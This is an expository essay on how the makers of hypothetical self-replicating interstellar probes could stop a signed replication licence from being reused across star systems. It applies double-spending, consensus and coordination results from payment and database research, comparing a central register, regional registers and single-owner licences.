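# Preventing reuse of replication licences without a shared interstellar ledger

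## How one signed licence can authorize many probes

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, gathers raw material there and builds copies of itself, which travel on to other stars. Nobody has built one. Engineers and astronomers have studied the idea since about 1980, partly because such probes could be a cheap way to explore the Galaxy and partly because they might multiply without limit. One possible safeguard is a replication licence, a statement signed by the probe's makers that permits a set number of new probes. A new probe would not start without a valid licence.

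A licence is data, so a probe that can copy itself can also copy its licence. Probes in several star systems could then each use a copy, and news of one use would take years to reach the others. Designers of digital money call this problem double-spending, where someone uses one token more than once by presenting copies to parties who have not compared records.

### The probe and the licence check

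The engineer Robert Freitas produced the first detailed design for a self-replicating probe in 1980. He proposed a 450-tonne robotic factory as the payload of a fusion-powered starship, as Ellery (2022) recounts in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*. After landing, the factory would grow to full capacity using its own excavators, chemical processors and assembly robots. Ellery expects a probe to take a few years at most to copy itself, and about a century to reach the next star at a tenth of the speed of light. The attraction is largely economic, since the sending civilization pays only for the first probe, as Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*.

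Carl Sagan and William Newman objected in 1983 that no prudent civilization would release self-replicating probes, because a mutated line could overcome any limit on its reproduction and consume the matter of the Galaxy. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, answers with the physicist Frank Tipler's earlier point that designers can build in restrictions so deep that a faulty copy never starts. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum, a short number that is computed from a file and changes if the file does, might be enough. Error-correcting codes, which Ellery favours, serve the same purpose. These measures protect against corrupted copies, but a reused licence is an exact copy, so it passes the checksum, and error correction only makes the duplicate more reliable.

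Controlling the number of new probes requires a different mechanism. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) discusses replicators that depend on supplied parts or broadcast instructions. It also describes an "embedded replication veto", an automatic switch inside the machine that blocks replication under defined circumstances. A licence check is a veto of this kind.

1. The issuer, the authority whose signature makes a licence valid, writes a statement such as "this permits one new probe" and signs it.
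2. The issuer sends the statement and signature to a probe already in space, or stores them in the probe's memory before launch. This probe is the parent.
3. The parent builds a copy, the daughter. One component of the daughter is a verifier, which holds the information needed to recognize the issuer's signature.
4. The parent loads the licence into the daughter. The verifier checks it, and the daughter starts only if the check succeeds.

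This arrangement has an advantage over sending parts because the issuer can wait until long after launch to decide how many probes to allow, then send the permission by radio.

There appears to be no published protocol for signed probe licences. The research on reuse concerns payments, computer chips and databases. Applying its results to probes is an inference beyond what the researchers claimed.

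### What a signature proves

A digital signature is the electronic counterpart of a written one. It gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards, according to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* explains that a computer represents the signature as a string of bits. The signatory generates it with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

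Some notation makes the limits of this clearer. Let m be the statement in the licence, sk the issuer's private key and pk the public key. The issuer computes a signature

σ = Sign(sk, m)

and the licence is the pair (m, σ). The daughter's verifier computes

Verify(pk, m, σ)

and gets "accept" or "reject". Without sk, nobody can feasibly find a signature that passes for a new statement. If a parent changes "one new probe" to "ten new probes", m changes, the old σ no longer fits, and the verifier rejects the licence. So acceptance is good evidence that the issuer signed exactly this permission.

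A valid signature is no evidence of how often anyone has used the licence. Verification depends on the public key pk, the message m and the signature σ, and using the licence changes none of them, so the thousandth check repeats the first calculation and gives the same answer. Copies made before or after a use also have the same bits as the original.

Adding more detail to the statement does not solve this problem. Suppose the issuer numbers its licences, so that m reads "licence 4711, for one new probe". Every copy of that licence carries the same number, so a verifier still cannot tell one copy from another. The number helps only if the verifier can also obtain a list of the numbers already used. An expiry date shortens the period in which copies work but does not limit how many can be used during that period.

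A signature remains valid however many times it is checked, which is useful for most purposes. In the abstract to the signature standard, Chen, Moody and colleagues note that the recipient of signed data can use the signature as evidence to convince a third party of who signed. A signed contract, for example, should persuade every court that examines it. But a one-daughter licence should stop working after it has authorized one daughter, and an ordinary signature does not.

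Stronger signatures do not prevent a parent probe from reusing a licence, because reuse requires no forgery. In August 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce approved two standards for signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers, which threaten older schemes. An issuer whose licences must remain unforgeable for centuries would have good reason to use the new ones.

The designers also can't simply remove the parent's ability to copy. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) follows the mathematician John von Neumann in treating the copying of stored instructions from parent to offspring as a fundamental requirement of self-replication. In Ellery's design, a copying head scans the parent's memory and writes the contents into a blank memory of the same type. If the licence is stored in ordinary memory, the equipment that copies the probe's building instructions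 will copy the licence too.

### One licence in ten star systems

A parent probe that receives a licence for one daughter can keep it and transmit copies to nine other probes, each at a different star. All ten probes then build a daughter and load the same licence. In each system, the verifier finds that the signature is valid, and that the statement is unaltered and permits one new probe. Only one new probe is present, so the verifier accepts the licence and the daughter starts. Across the ten systems, a licence for one daughter has been used to start ten.

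None of the ten verifiers has made a mistake. Even if each kept a log of the licences already used in its own system, the log would show no earlier use of this one. The problem is the total number of uses across all the systems, which no single system has on record.

Ellery gives the local density of stars as about 0.004 per cubic light year, or one star in a cube about 6.3 light years on a side. Sending a question by radio to a neighbour at that distance and receiving the reply would take more than twelve years. By Ellery's estimate of the building time, the daughter probe would be complete well before the reply arrived.

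A few extra births would hardly matter if the extra probes were sterile. They are not, and the error compounds. Ellery's formula for the population is

P = (1 + r)^i

where r is the number of daughters that each probe builds per generation and i is the number of generations, starting from a single probe. The 1 stands for the parent, which survives and goes on reproducing. Suppose the issuer grants every probe one licence per generation, each for one daughter. Then r = 1, the population doubles each time, and after ten generations there are 1,024 probes. If every parent uses each licence twice, r = 2, the population triples each time, and the same ten generations give 59,049.

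| Daughters per parent per generation | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each licence used once) | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 2 (each licence used twice) | 3 | 243 | 59,049 |
| 10 (each licence used ten times) | 11 | 161,051 | 25,937,424,601 |

One extra use per licence therefore multiplies the final population by about 58. The issuer would not have sent licences for the unauthorized daughters, but a parent can give them copies of its own licences. In the extreme case, a single licence would cover all 59,048 births after the first probe.

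The formula gives an upper bound because it leaves out lost probes and shortages of material, and Ellery expects expansion to slow as the probes fill the space around them. His companion paper on probes and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence sums (1 + r)^i over all generations, which counts each surviving parent again in every generation. The single term (1 + r)^i gives the number of probes in existence at one moment, which is what a licensing scheme is meant to limit. At a century per crossing, ten generations would take about a thousand years.

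### Kent's duplication problem

The physicist Adrian Kent describes the same difficulty for money in *S-money* (2019). The paper is mainly about fast trading on Earth, where the time a signal takes between markets can already affect a transaction, and it mentions interplanetary and interstellar markets only in passing. In Kent's simplest case, which involves no signature, a bank generates a secret random string, assigns it a value and gives it to a customer. The bank also sends the string to all its agents that a signal can reach from the place and time of issue. The customer may take the string to any of these agents, who checks it against his records, pays out, and reports the payment to every agent a signal can still reach, so that none of them will honour the string later.

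The customer, however, has agents of her own. She gives copies of the string to two of them, who present it at points Z and Z′. Each point is a place at a particular time, and the two are spacelike separated, meaning that no signal from either can reach the other. The bank's agents at Z and Z′ each find no earlier use of the string and pay. Both have followed their instructions, and neither could have known about the other's payment.

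Better instructions would not have saved the agents. Suppose the customer could present the string only at Z, only at Z′, or at both. Nothing that happens at Z′ can reach the agent at Z in time, so he has the same string and the same records in the first case and the third. If he pays in the first, he also pays in the third. The same reasoning applies to his colleague at Z′. Any fixed rule that accepts the string at either place alone therefore leads the agents to pay twice when the customer presents it at both.

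The argument depends on three conditions that a designer could try to change: the customer can copy the string, she can spend it at either point, and the agents answer immediately instead of waiting for news. Examining the string more carefully doesn't change any of them.

For probes, the issuer acts as the bank, the parent as the customer, and the verifiers as the bank's agents. Kent's agents recognize the string because the bank has sent it to them, whereas a verifier needs only the issuer's public key to check a licence, even one that the issuer signed long after the probe left home. The signature therefore lets a verifier at a remote star recognize a genuine licence, but it does not provide a record of whether the licence has been used.

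Kent also allows for any limit on signalling that both parties trust, not only the speed of light. He observes that in one sense the problem was larger before the telegraph and radio, when messages moved slowly. For probes without interstellar radio, news would again travel no faster than ships. At a tenth of light speed, word of a used licence would take about 63 years to cross 6.3 light years. Some safety measures would make the problem worse. *To evolve or not to evolve* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) proposes removing transmissions between replicators on the Moon so that they cannot pool computing power. Interstellar probes built on that principle could not warn one another about used licences.

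### Three ways to exceed a licence

A licensed population could outgrow its permission if a verifier malfunctions and accepts a forged licence or allows replication without one. Ellery describes a similar weakness in his replication counter, where the failure of an added counting mechanism could start uncontrolled replication. Careful manufacture and redundant parts are the natural remedies.

This section concerns a different fault, reuse by a parent. The parent loads a genuine licence into more daughters than the licence permits, or passes copies to other parents. This can happen without sabotage or an evolved change in the probe's goals. A parent that restarts from an old backup may still have the licence recorded as unused, and its software would then use the licence again.

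Finally, a parent or an outside party might rebuild a probe without a verifier. This would defeat any licensing scheme, because the probe would not check whether it had a licence or whether that licence had already been used.

Reuse is therefore worth considering only if every daughter has an intact verifier that contains the right public key and works as designed, and I assume this from here on. The assumption is generous because the parent builds the verifier, and a parent with software bad enough to reuse licences might also build a bad verifier. Wiley estimates that exploring the whole Galaxy would involve about 100 billion replications, roughly one for each star. Machines far from the issuer would build all of the verifiers except those in the first probes.

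## The case for a shared record, and what distance does to it

The most direct way to prevent reuse is to keep a record of used licences that every verifier checks before its daughter starts. In 2008 Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, made a good argument, about digital money, that nothing else will work. Someone who receives a coin needs to know that no earlier owner has already spent it, and they can only be sure that a transaction never happened if they know about every transaction that did.

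The difficulty is proving that a licence has not been used. One report from anywhere is enough to show that a parent has used licence 4711, but to show that no parent has, a verifier needs reports from every system where a parent could have used it. If the report from one system is missing, the verifier cannot rule out that the licence was used there.

### Rules that separate sites can keep

In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) turned this intuition into a test for when several servers can accept changes to a shared database without coordinating and still keep a given rule. Let D₁ and D₂ be two states that separate servers can reach from a common starting point, with neither server breaking the rule on its own copy. Let D₁ ⊔ D₂ be the result of merging them. The changes are "invariant confluent" if D₁ ⊔ D₂ obeys the rule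 for every such pair.

Bailis and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. If it holds, each server can check its own changes and proceed. If it fails, no design can preserve the rule while also letting every server answer from its own copy and ensuring that the copies eventually agree.

Their example is a payroll in which no two employees may share an ID number. One server adds Stan with number 5 while another adds Mary with number 5. Each copy is valid, but the merged copy has two employees with the same number. The rule "Each licence may start one daughter, anywhere" fails in the same way, because each system's log can be valid while the merged log has two daughters for licence 4711. A limit on the total population fails too. If the limit is 1,000 and 999 probes are on record, two systems can each approve one more birth, which brings the total to 1,001.

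However, the result of the test depends on the exact rule and operation. If the servers may choose the ID numbers themselves, each can draw from its own range, and no two employees will share a number. Bailis and colleagues therefore class uniqueness as impossible to guarantee without coordination when the user demands a specific value, but possible when any unused value will do. So the argument for a shared record applies to licences that any system may accept, but not to a licence that only one system could accept.

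Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, brings this test and several related results under one criterion. Roughly, a system can announce a result without coordination if further input can only add to the result and never contradict it. In his example, three voters hold an election. Once two ballots for the same candidate have arrived, the winner can be announced safely because the third ballot can't change the result. If there is one ballot for each candidate, the third could still decide the election, so a final announcement that nobody has won is safe only after an official closes the polls. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable decision a commitment.

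Once licence 4711 has been used, no later report can make that fact false, as with the settled election. But a decision to start because nobody else has used the licence relies on a claim that a later report could contradict, like the announcement that nobody has won. A verifier can safely act on that claim only after somebody makes a commitment that rules out every other use.

### Broken links and slow links

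A well-known theorem seems to make matters worse. In *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), Gilbert and Lynch proved that a service spread over several machines cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Consistency means that the service answers as if one machine had handled all the requests in turn. Availability means that every working machine eventually answers every request. Partition tolerance means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

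In the proof, the machines are split into two groups and the network loses every message between them. A client asks the first group to change a stored value, for instance to mark licence 4711 as used. Availability requires that group to complete the request. Another client then asks the second group for the value. That group has received no messages, so it is in the same state as if the licence had never been used. It has to answer, so it wrongly returns "unused". Gilbert and Lynch show that giving the machines clocks and a known maximum delay does not help, as long as messages can still be lost.

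Distance alone doesn't rule out an interstellar register, because it delays messages without destroying them. The theorem's definition of availability sets no time limit, so a machine that answers after a decade still counts as available. Gilbert and Lynch describe a simple arrangement in which one designated machine holds the value and the others forward every request to it. This arrangement is always consistent, and it answers every request as long as the messages get through.

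The theorem does bear on what a verifier should do when a link fails. In the timed version of the central arrangement, a machine waits for twice the maximum message time plus the processing time. If no reply arrives, it concludes that a message was lost and gives its best local answer, which may be out of date. This fallback would be a mistake for a licence check, because the best local answer is usually "unused" and acting on it may permit a second birth. If the verifier instead refuses when no reply arrives, a transmitter failure leaves a daughter idle.

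### Block times between stars

Bitcoin has no designated machine and anyone may join, so the participants need another way to agree on one record. They use a blockchain, a sequence of blocks that each contain a batch of transactions, a pointer to the previous block and the solution to a puzzle.

To solve the puzzle, a participant looks for a number η that satisfies

H(h, η, m) < D

where h is the pointer, m is the batch of transactions and D is a threshold that sets the difficulty. H is a hash function, which turns any data into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation, so the participant can only keep guessing. Whoever finds a solution broadcasts the new block. Participants switch to the longest chain they have seen, and a payee waits until several later blocks follow the payment before treating it as final.

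Delay weakens this system. While a new block is travelling, honest participants who have not received it go on extending the old chain, and much of their work goes to waste. An attacker who builds a private chain in one place wastes nothing. Pass, Seeman and shelat, in *Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol in Asynchronous Networks*, worked out in 2017 how much delay the protocol can stand. They divide time into short rounds. Let α be the probability that some honest participant finds a block in a given round, β the number of blocks that the attacker can expect to find in a round, and Δ the longest message delay, in rounds. Honest participants will agree on all but the last few blocks, with a risk of failure that shrinks exponentially as "the last few" grows, if for some δ greater than zero

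α(1 − (2Δ + 2)α) ≥ (1 + δ)β.

Honest participants must find blocks faster than the attacker, even after a deduction for delay. The deduction grows with Δ, the limit on delay, so a slower network needs harder puzzles and rarer blocks. If the delay has no limit, even an attacker with a small share of the computing power can defeat the protocol.

In practice, security depends on c, the average time between blocks divided by the maximum delay. Bitcoin produces a block about every ten minutes, and Pass and colleagues assume a delay of ten seconds, so c is 60. The protocol then tolerates an attacker with up to 49.57 per cent of the computing power. The ratio doesn't need to be this high, since a one-minute delay lowers c to 10 but reduces the limit only to 47.2 per cent.

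The same condition gives block times for a chain shared with the nearest star, about 4.25 light years away. When Δ is large, the condition becomes approximately

(1 − ρ)(1 − 2(1 − ρ)/c) > ρ

where ρ is the attacker's share. This approximation reproduces both published limits, and the last two rows of the table extend it to smaller ratios.

| Block time divided by delay (c) | Largest attacker tolerated | Years per block | Years for six blocks |
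|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 49.57% | 255 | 1,530 |
| 10 | 47.2% | 42.5 | 255 |
| 4 | 41.4% | 17 | 102 |
| 2 | none | 8.5 | 51 |

Bitcoin users commonly wait for six blocks before they trust a large payment. At Bitcoin's ratio, a daughter at the nearest star would wait 1,530 years for six blocks. A designer could shorten the wait by choosing a lower ratio, but competing chains would then be more common, so six blocks would give less assurance.

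For a chain covering the whole Galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years across, Bitcoin Wiki's *Bitcoin in the far future* gives a block interval of roughly a million years, or ten times the light travel time across the network. Ladha (2016), in *Hypothetical Problems concerning the Theory of Relativity on Cryptographic Currency Implementations*, also ties the block time to the network's greatest distance and concludes that a universal decentralized currency is infeasible. The conclusion is sound, but some of his formulas allow block times that are too short. For two planets orbiting the same star, he requires only that the block time exceed the average of their orbital radii, measured in light travel time. That average is half the greatest distance between them, a ratio of 0.5, whereas the guarantee that Pass and colleagues prove no longer holds even at a ratio of 2.

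With probes, the maximum delay grows as the population spreads, so the puzzles would have to keep getting harder. The protocol also assumes that honest participants hold most of the computing power. A machine that can copy itself can presumably build computers, so a parent trying to reuse licences might build enough to hold most of the computing power itself.

Agreement across stars is still possible. Much of the difficulty comes from letting anyone join, which an issuer doesn't need to allow. Pass and colleagues point out that when the participants are known in advance, a protocol designed for a network without delays also works in a slow one if every honest participant waits out the maximum delay before responding to a message. Four rounds of messages to the nearest star would then take about 17 years. The issuer would need a list of members, enough of them honest, but the wait would only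 be decades.

### Bitcoin on Earth and Mars

The problem arises even within the solar system. Mars is 3 to 22 light minutes from Earth, which is enough to disrupt Bitcoin's ten-minute block time. The Bitcoin Wiki describes colonists taking a fifth of Bitcoin's computing power to Mars. By the time one of their blocks reaches Earth, miners there have usually found another for the same position. Both planets then adopt the longer Earth chain, and nearly all the colonists' work is lost.

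Puente and Puente (2025), in *Bitcoin as an Interplanetary Monetary Standard with Proof-of-Transit Timestamping*, estimate the block time a shared chain would need. They approximate the share of wasted blocks as the round-trip delay divided by the block time. With a 44-minute round trip, keeping that share to 5 per cent requires a block time of 880 minutes, or about 14.7 hours. They present the figure as a heuristic, not a proof. For the 8.5-year round trip to the nearest star, the same rule gives a block time of 170 years, the same order of magnitude as the 255 years at Bitcoin's ratio.

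They propose to keep Bitcoin's ten-minute blocks and its main chain on Earth. Mars would run its own chain, probably managed at first by a group of known operators. Its coins would exchange one for one with bitcoins, and payments within Mars would settle there without waiting for Earth.

Payments between the planets would get longer deadlines. Some Bitcoin payments have a time limit, counted in blocks, after which the sender can reclaim the money. Puente and Puente lengthen the limit by

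(round-trip time + allowance for interruptions) ÷ block time

rounded up to a whole block. For a 44-minute round trip and a one-hour allowance this comes to 11 blocks. Added to a usual margin of 144 blocks and two more for retries, it makes 157 blocks, or about 26 hours. Relay stations would also sign receipts showing when each message arrived and left. Each receipt would include a hash of the one before, so that nobody could later remove or reorder the stages of the journey without detection. The receipts provide evidence for disputes, but they can't guarantee that a message arrives.

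This design exists only on paper, but it divides the work sensibly. Each planet decides promptly about the coins it holds, and only transfers between planets have to wait. The deadlines can in principle be extended to cover any distance. A round trip of 8.5 years would add about 447,000 blocks to them.

### A register kept by the issuer

Nakamoto considered a simpler arrangement than a blockchain, in which a central mint checks every transaction. The objection was that the whole currency would then depend on the company that ran the mint. This objection has much less force for replication licences. Every verifier already trusts the issuer, whose signature decides which licences exist, and an issuer that wanted more births could simply sign more licences. It can keep the register alone. (Payments need no consensus even without a mint, as the next section explains.)

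A register of this kind could work as follows.

1. The parent builds the daughter's verifier first. The verifier generates a nonce, a number meant for use only once.
2. The parent sends the issuer the number of the licence and the nonce.
3. The issuer looks up the licence. If nobody has used it, the issuer marks it as used and signs a reply that contains both numbers.
4. The verifier checks the signature and its own nonce, and lets the daughter start.

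The nonce is essential because a reply that read only "licence 4711 approved" would itself be a licence, which the parent could copy to ten systems. With the nonce, only the verifier that generated it can use the reply. If two parents submit the same licence, the issuer approves the first request to arrive and refuses the other. A parent whose reply is lost can ask again with the same nonce, and the issuer can safely repeat its answer.

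Hellerstein's work helps explain why one register is enough. In his account, coordination is well placed when an early stage of a system makes all the commitments that the later stages need, and no others. Here the only commitment is the choice of daughter for each licence. Once the issuer has made that choice, the signed result can travel anywhere without further checks, and other star systems need no copy of the register.

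The check adds a delay of one round trip between the parent and the issuer. Kent considers the same kind of check for his digital tokens, with the bank's agents consulting each other or a central server before they pay. He estimates the delay at about twice the time light takes to cross the network, and concludes that the check would not be viable for interplanetary or interstellar markets. He is concerned with traders who react to local prices as fast as they can. Probes spend decades in flight, so his conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to them.

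A signal takes 8.5 years to travel from a parent at the nearest star to home and back. The flight there takes 42.5 years at a tenth of the speed of light. If the parent asked only on arrival, the check would add a fifth to the time between leaving home and starting a daughter, not counting building time. Part of the wait would overlap with the building, which Ellery expects to take a few years at most.

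The parent could avoid the wait for its first daughter by carrying a finished verifier on the journey. If it sent the nonce home about 7.7 years before arrival, the issuer's reply would reach it as it arrived. For several daughters at the same star, it could build all the verifiers early and send their nonces together, so that they needed only one round trip.

Relying on a single register still has drawbacks. If the issuer disappears or its transmitter fails, reproduction stops everywhere. Such a failure would be disastrous for money but may be acceptable or even desirable for a safety device. An issuer that wanted its probes to keep exploring after its civilization was gone would need a different scheme.

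### When the wait is affordable

Let d be the distance in light years between one star and the next, R the distance from the parent to the register, and v the probe's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The flight takes d/v years and the check takes 2R years, so

wait ÷ flight = 2vR/d.

At the first star, R equals d, so the length of the check relative to the flight depends only on the probe's speed. A probe travelling at one hundredth of light speed would take 425 years to reach the nearest star, and an 8.5-year check would add 2 per cent. At half the speed of light, the check would take as long as the flight. At nine tenths, the probe would arrive in 4.7 years and then wait 8.5 years, losing much of the benefit of its speed.

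Distance from home matters more in the long run, because the register gets farther away with each flight even if the flights get no longer. The figures below are for probes that travel at a tenth of light speed between stars 4.25 light years apart.

| Distance to the register (light years) | Round trip (years) | Compared with a 42.5-year flight |
|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 8.5 | one fifth |
| 21.25 | 42.5 | equal |
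| 102 | 204 | 4.8 times |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | about 4,700 times |

The waits also add up from one generation to the next. Suppose a line of probes moves directly away from home and each parent asks for approval on arrival. After 24 flights, the line has covered 102 light years, with 1,020 years spent in flight and 2,550 spent waiting for approval. Over the full width of the Galaxy, the flights would take about a million years and the waits about 2.4 billion. Asking during the flight would help little at such distances, because it would save at most one flight time per generation.

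A register at home therefore suits slow probes that explore the nearest stars. Beyond about twenty light years, it would become the main limit on expansion. Some issuers might welcome slower growth, but one that wanted to explore the Galaxy would not.

Regional registers would shorten the wait. If the issuer accepted a check that took as long as one flight, each register could serve a sphere 21.25 light years in radius, which contains about 160 stars at the local density of 0.004 stars per cubic light year. Covering the 100 billion replications in Wiley's estimate would take more than 600 million registers, and probes would have to build nearly all of them. The issuer would also have to trust each one as it trusts its own. A register that restarted from an old backup could lose its record of an approval and give the same licence to a second daughter.

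Even with reliable registers, a licence could be used twice if two regions were free to accept it at the same time. The issuer would therefore have to assign each licence to one region in advance. A licence could still move later, but the old region would have to cancel it first, and the new region could not accept it until it received word of the cancellation.

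## The case for giving each licence one place of use

If an issuer assigns a licence to one region, every other region will refuse it, so those regions don't need to check whether anyone has used it. Similarly, if only one probe can use a licence, the record of its use can stay aboard that probe, where checking it takes no longer than reading local memory. This is consistent with Bailis and colleagues' finding that servers can keep ID numbers unique without coordinating, as long as each server draws from its own range.

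### Nonces and local logs

A licence number can serve as a nonce, but it prevents reuse only at a verifier that has already recorded it. Suppose verifier A accepts licence 4711 and records it in its local log. A will refuse the licence a second time, but verifier B will accept a copy because its own log has no entry for it.

If the daughters keep the only logs, a parent can reuse a licence within a single star system. Each daughter comes with a new verifier whose log is empty, so the parent can start a dozen daughters side by side with the same licence.

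Software has the same weakness. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies AI agents that hand parts of a spending budget to other agents. Programmers often attach a key to each request so that a retry does not repeat a payment. The key can stop one receiver from acting twice on the same request, but it does not help if two receivers keep separate records or if the sender spends the same money again under a new key.

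One fix is to name a single verifier in the licence. If it reads "licence 4711, for one new probe, valid only at verifier A", verifier B refuses it regardless of what B's log contains. A's log is then a complete record of the licence's use, since no other verifier could have accepted it.

The natural choice for the named verifier is the parent's, which checked the parent's own licence at birth and can keep working afterwards. It would look up licence 4711 in its log, record the use and sign an approval for the daughter. The licence cannot name the daughter's own verifier, which does not yet exist when the issuer signs. The issuer could assign it an identity in advance, but the parent would have to carry that identity as data and could build it into ten daughters.

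The parent could copy this approval, just as it could copy a bare approval from the issuer's register, and the remedy is the same. In this second repair, the daughter's verifier generates its own nonce, called a fresh challenge.

1. The issuer signs a licence that names the public key of the parent's verifier.
2. The daughter's verifier generates a nonce N and sends it to the parent.
3. The parent's verifier looks up licence 4711 in its log. If nobody has used it, the verifier records the use and signs the pair (4711, N).
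4. The daughter's verifier checks the issuer's signature on the licence, the parent's signature on the pair, and its own nonce.

Let pk_I be the issuer's public key, pk_P the parent's, σ the issuer's signature on the licence m, and τ the parent's signature. The daughter starts only if

Verify(pk_I, m, σ) = accept and Verify(pk_P, (4711, N), τ) = accept.

Another parent cannot use a copy of the licence, because it lacks the private key that matches pk_P. The procedure works like the issuer's register, except that the parent takes the issuer's place. The whole exchange happens in one star system, so there is no need to wait for a distant reply.

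A fresh challenge ties each approval to one daughter, so each entry in the log corresponds to only one birth. The log is still needed to count the approvals, because a parent that kept no count could approve a hundred challenges under one licence.

Each daughter's nonce must also be different. Many computers calculate random numbers from a stored starting value. If the parent copied that value into every daughter, they would all generate the same nonce, and one approval would start them all. Each verifier therefore needs a physical source of randomness, such as electrical noise. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that any two of the 100 billion daughters in Wiley's estimate would share one is about one in 70 quadrillion.

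### One owner or several

Research on payments supports the idea that a single owner can keep its own record. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) proved that a payment system can prevent double-spending without putting all payments into one agreed order. Bitcoin and many later systems use such an order, and many people had assumed it was necessary.

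The proof uses a measure of difficulty called the consensus number. In the consensus problem, several processes (running programs) each propose a value and must all settle on the same one. The consensus number of an object is the largest number of processes that can solve this problem using objects of that type and ordinary memory they can all read and write. An object with consensus number 1 is no more useful for reaching agreement than the memory alone.

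Guerraoui and colleagues show that a payment system has consensus number 1 if each account has one owner. Before paying, the owner works out its balance as

initial balance + incoming payments − outgoing payments.

The owner's information may be out of date, but it cannot overstate the balance. The owner made every outgoing payment itself, so it cannot have missed one. It may have missed an incoming payment, but then the true balance would be higher. If the owner's figures show enough money for a payment, the owner can make it.

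The situation changes when several owners share an account, because each may not know about a payment that another made. Guerraoui and colleagues prove that an account with k owners has consensus number k. Half of the proof shows how the owners can use such an account to agree on a winner. The account starts with a balance of 2k, and owner number p tries to withdraw 2k − p. Any two of these withdrawals add up to at least 2k + 1, so only the first can succeed. It leaves a balance of p, the winner's number, so every owner can see who won.

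With three owners, for example, the account starts with 6 and the owners try to withdraw 5, 4 and 3. Only one withdrawal can succeed, so the balance ends at 1, 2 or 3, and all three adopt the proposal of the owner with that number. A shared account that prevents overspending is therefore at least as hard to build as agreement among its owners. The other half of the proof shows that agreement among those k owners is also enough, so nobody else has to take part.

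If any of ten parents may use a licence, they would have to agree on which of them uses it, and agreement takes years if they are at different stars. A licence that names one parent avoids this delay because that parent has nobody to consult.

### When the owner is dishonest

The proof for a single owner assumes that the owner may crash but never departs from its program, and that every process can read a shared memory. On a real network, a dishonest owner could tell each of two payees that it is spending its last coin with them. Signing two conflicting statements and showing each to a different party is called equivocation.

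Guerraoui and colleagues have a protocol for this case too, which avoids consensus but relies on secure broadcast. Secure broadcast prevents a sender from giving different parties conflicting versions of a message. *AT2* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2018) describes one form of secure broadcast, which works if fewer than a third of the processes are dishonest.

1. The owner gives its payment the next number in its own sequence and sends it to every process.
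2. Each process signs an acknowledgement if it has not yet seen a payment with that number from that owner.
3. The owner collects acknowledgements from more than two thirds of the processes and sends the collection to everyone.
4. A process accepts the payment once it has the collection and has accepted all the owner's earlier payments.

With ten processes, of which at most three are dishonest, the owner needs seven acknowledgements for each payment. Any two groups of seven share at least four processes, and at least one of those four is honest. An honest process acknowledges only one payment with a given number, so the owner can't collect seven acknowledgements for each of two conflicting payments. If it tries, it may get neither through. For shared accounts, Guerraoui and colleagues note that conflicting messages may block an account but never let it double-spend.

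In trials with up to 100 processes, this method handled between 1.5 and 6 times as many payments as a system based on consensus. For probes, though, the number of payments matters less than the time it takes for acknowledgements to arrive. If the participating systems fill a sphere of radius R light years evenly and the parent is at the centre, the nearest two thirds of them extend to about 0.87R. The parent then waits at least

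2 × (2/3)^(1/3) × R ≈ 1.75R years.

For a region 21.25 light years in radius, this wait is about 37 years, compared with 42.5 years for a round trip between the centre and the edge. For a flat disc as wide as the Galaxy, it is about 82,000 years. A broadcast of this kind would therefore save little time over a register.

The protocol also needs a fixed list of participants, but the population of probes keeps growing. *AT2* includes a version for larger networks in which each process sends messages to a random sample of the others. Although this reduces the number of messages, a random sample of probes across the Galaxy would still include very distant ones. A dishonest parent might also build enough dishonest descendants to exceed the one-third limit.

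A single owner removes the need for agreement, but witnesses are still needed unless the owner is honest. To work without interstellar delays, a scheme must therefore rely on something local to keep the owner honest.

### Kent's fixed-path money

Kent's fixed-path money solves the duplication problem by relying on a trusted bank agent at every point where the customer might spend a token. The only condition it adds to the simple scheme of copied strings is that the customer must declare in advance where the token will next be valid.

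Suppose the customer receives the token at point P. She tells the bank's agent there that she wants to use it at a later point Q, and the agent sends a confirmation to the agent at Q. At Q she can either spend the token or name another point, R. If she names R, the agent at Q sends the agent at R a confirmation along with the one from P. Whoever pays out checks the token and the whole chain of confirmations.

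The customer can still copy the string and give it to agents at two spacelike separated points, Z and Z′. But the bank's agent confirms only one next point at every step, so the chain can't lead to both. At least one of the two agents therefore has no confirmation and refuses to pay. The scheme changes the second of the three conditions behind the duplication problem, the customer's freedom to spend at either point.

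Distance causes much less trouble for licences tied to one place than for a register. The confirmation travels one way by radio, so it would reach the nearest star decades before the probe did. The same holds for each later flight, however far the probes have spread, whereas an answer from a register takes longer the farther the probes are from home.

An unexplored star has no agent to receive a confirmation, so the travelling probe's own verifier would have to receive it before departure. For example, a parent at P could assign its licence to a daughter leaving for Q. The verifier at P would mark the licence as transferred, sign a confirmation naming the daughter's key, and reject any further use or transfer of the licence.

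If the verifier at P hears nothing more, it must not take the licence back. Zhu and Wang show why with an agent that sends a payment request and receives no reply. The request may have failed, or it may have succeeded with the reply still on its way. The agent's records are the same in both cases, and waiting longer doesn't show which happened. If the agent treats the money as unspent, someone may spend it again before the original payment goes through. In their protocol, a transferred right therefore belongs to nobody until the receiver accepts it or the sender obtains proof that the receiver never will.

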